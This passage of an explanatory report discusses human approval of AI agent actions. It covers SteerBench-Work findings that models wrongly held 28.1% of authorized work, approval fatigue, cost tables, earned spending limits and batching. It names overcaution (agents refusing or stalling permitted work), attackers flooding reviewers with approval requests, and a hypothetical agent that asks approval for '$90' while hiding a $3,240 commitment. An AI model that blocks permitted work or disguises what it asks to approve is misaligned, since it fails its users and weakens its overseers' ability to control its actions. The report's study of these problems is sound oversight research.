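An approval step can also fail because the agent stops for things it already has permission to do. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 106 workplace scenarios, each describing an action the agent is about to take and the evidence available. The agent should proceed in 56 scenarios and hold the action for review in the other 50. The test covered 30 combinations of AI model and reasoning setting. Each combination attempted every scenario five times, and the majority answer counted.

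The models wrongly held authorized work in 471 of 1,677 cases, or 28.1%. They wrongly allowed unsafe work in 15 of 1,500, or 1.0%.

Many of the unnecessary holds came from safe scenarios that resembled a famous failure. In one failure scenario, a government agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a calculation that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In the matching safe scenario, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure, but 24 of the 30 still held it. Across all such scenarios, the models were right 98.5% of the time about the real incidents and 63.8% of the time about the safe versions.

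The size of the imbalance depends on who decides the right answers. When the majority view of three other raters decides them, the rate of wrongful holds rises to 41.1% and the rate of wrongful approvals falls to 0.36%, but the gap between incidents and safe versions shrinks from 34.6 points to about 4. The instructions may also have encouraged caution. They told models to ask when an action was materially risky and gave "external", "sensitive" and "costly" as examples, words that also describe many authorized actions. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings.

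The models only judged descriptions, and in DelegationBench agents asked for approval less often once they had tools and a task to finish. An office agent might therefore ask too often in a test but not often enough at work.

### How many questions a person can answer well

The more often an agent asks about harmless actions, the more a sensible approver will expect its requests to be harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of which a manager should refuse. At the error rates in SteerBench-Work, it would stop to ask about roughly 278 harmless actions and all ten bad ones, so a careful manager would approve about 97% of its requests. SteerBench-Work's scenarios were deliberately difficult, but even if the agent wrongly stopped for only 5% of harmless actions, a careful manager would still approve about 83% of its requests.

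Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Serdar and Mertayak cite. The calculation shows that careful users could have a similar approval rate if most requests were harmless. To distinguish careful approval from careless approval, a company could occasionally insert fake requests that any attentive manager would refuse, and count how many are approved.

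People who approve request after request may stop reading them. According to Bengio and colleagues, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have described this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by flooding a reviewer with approval requests or writing summaries that look harmless.

In Yan's study, the group that answered the most questions also blocked the most overreach, so the results do not show fatigue. But participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, so the study is weak evidence about someone who has answered prompts every day for a year.

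If attention does fall as questions increase, a lower limit can make a company less safe. The earlier table of 1,000 orders assumed that supervisors catch every bad order they see. Suppose instead that the share they catch, measured by value, falls from 100% with 20 questions a year to 50% with 1,000:

| Ask about orders above | Questions | Share caught | Losses that get through | Total cost at $5 a question |
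|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | n/a | $4,680 | $4,680 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 100% | $2,280 | $2,380 |
| $500 | 100 | 95% | $1,070 | $1,570 |
| $250 | 300 | 80% | $1,160 | $2,660 |
| $0 | 1,000 | 50% | $2,340 | $7,340 |

When the limit drops from $500 to $250, supervisors see more bad orders, but losses rise from $1,070 to $1,160 because tired supervisors miss some of the large orders they would have caught before. Losses would rise even if questions cost nothing. The attention figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

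### Batches and earned limits

Bengio and colleagues, whose report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, conclude that people cannot approve every action in a long task. They suggest several ways to use a reviewer's time better, including approving a plan before the agent starts, monitoring the agent as it works, and reviewing actions in batches.

Batching approval requests can make their combined size easier to notice. A manager who sees twelve $480 orders in one list, with a total of $5,760 at the bottom, is more likely to question them than one who gets twelve separate requests over a week. But batching delays some orders, and a manager can approve a long list as thoughtlessly as a single request.

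The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Users already do something similar. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests they are still watching.

The condition pL > c gives a rough idea of how long a record an agent needs. If a manager has carefully reviewed n orders and objected to none, p could still be as high as about 3/n, by the same rule of thumb as for rare frauds. A cautious value for the limit, c/p, is therefore

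c ÷ (3/n) = cn/3.

If each approval request costs $5, 60 clean orders justify a limit of $100, 300 justify $500, and 600 justify $1,000. If the manager approves orders carelessly and catches only half of the bad ones, it takes twice as many clean orders to justify the same limit. The agent should earn a separate limit for each kind of purchase, because 600 orders of paper are little evidence of how it would handle a software contract. It should also start its record again when its provider changes the model.

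Yan proposes a narrower way to learn from past answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could suggest an "allow" rule for that person and keep asking about everyone else. The user's repeated preferences become a commitment only when the user confirms the rule.

Payment companies have focused on recording what the user authorized. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires firms that let agents make payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Goodwin also recommends pausing for confirmation when the amount or the merchant is unusual.

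### What the manager sees before the contract

The three-year contract in order (b) can pass an approval step even if it triggers the limit. Suppose the agent correctly calculates that the commitment is $3,240, stops, and asks the manager, "Approve payment of $90 to the supplier?" The manager, who approves $200 orders every week, says yes.

Goodwin gives a similar example of an agent that books a flight to the right destination within the user's budget, but the ticket is useless because the connection leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The guide recommends alerting users to unfavourable terms before the purchase and keeping a record of what they reviewed.

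The request for the contract should begin with the $3,240 total, followed by the 36-month term and the fact that the company cannot cancel. It should also mention that the total is more than 16 times the usual order. The manager can then refuse or tell the agent to look for a contract the company can cancel. The company should treat an approval as covering only what the request disclosed, so a yes to "$90" authorizes one $90 payment, not the other 35.

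The company also has to decide what the agent does if the manager doesn't reply. The agent should treat silence as a no for the contract, because the company cannot undo a signature. The seller would take back the $520 order of paper in (a) for a small fee, so the agent could announce that order and place it after a short countdown unless the manager cancels, as Yan suggests for reversible actions.
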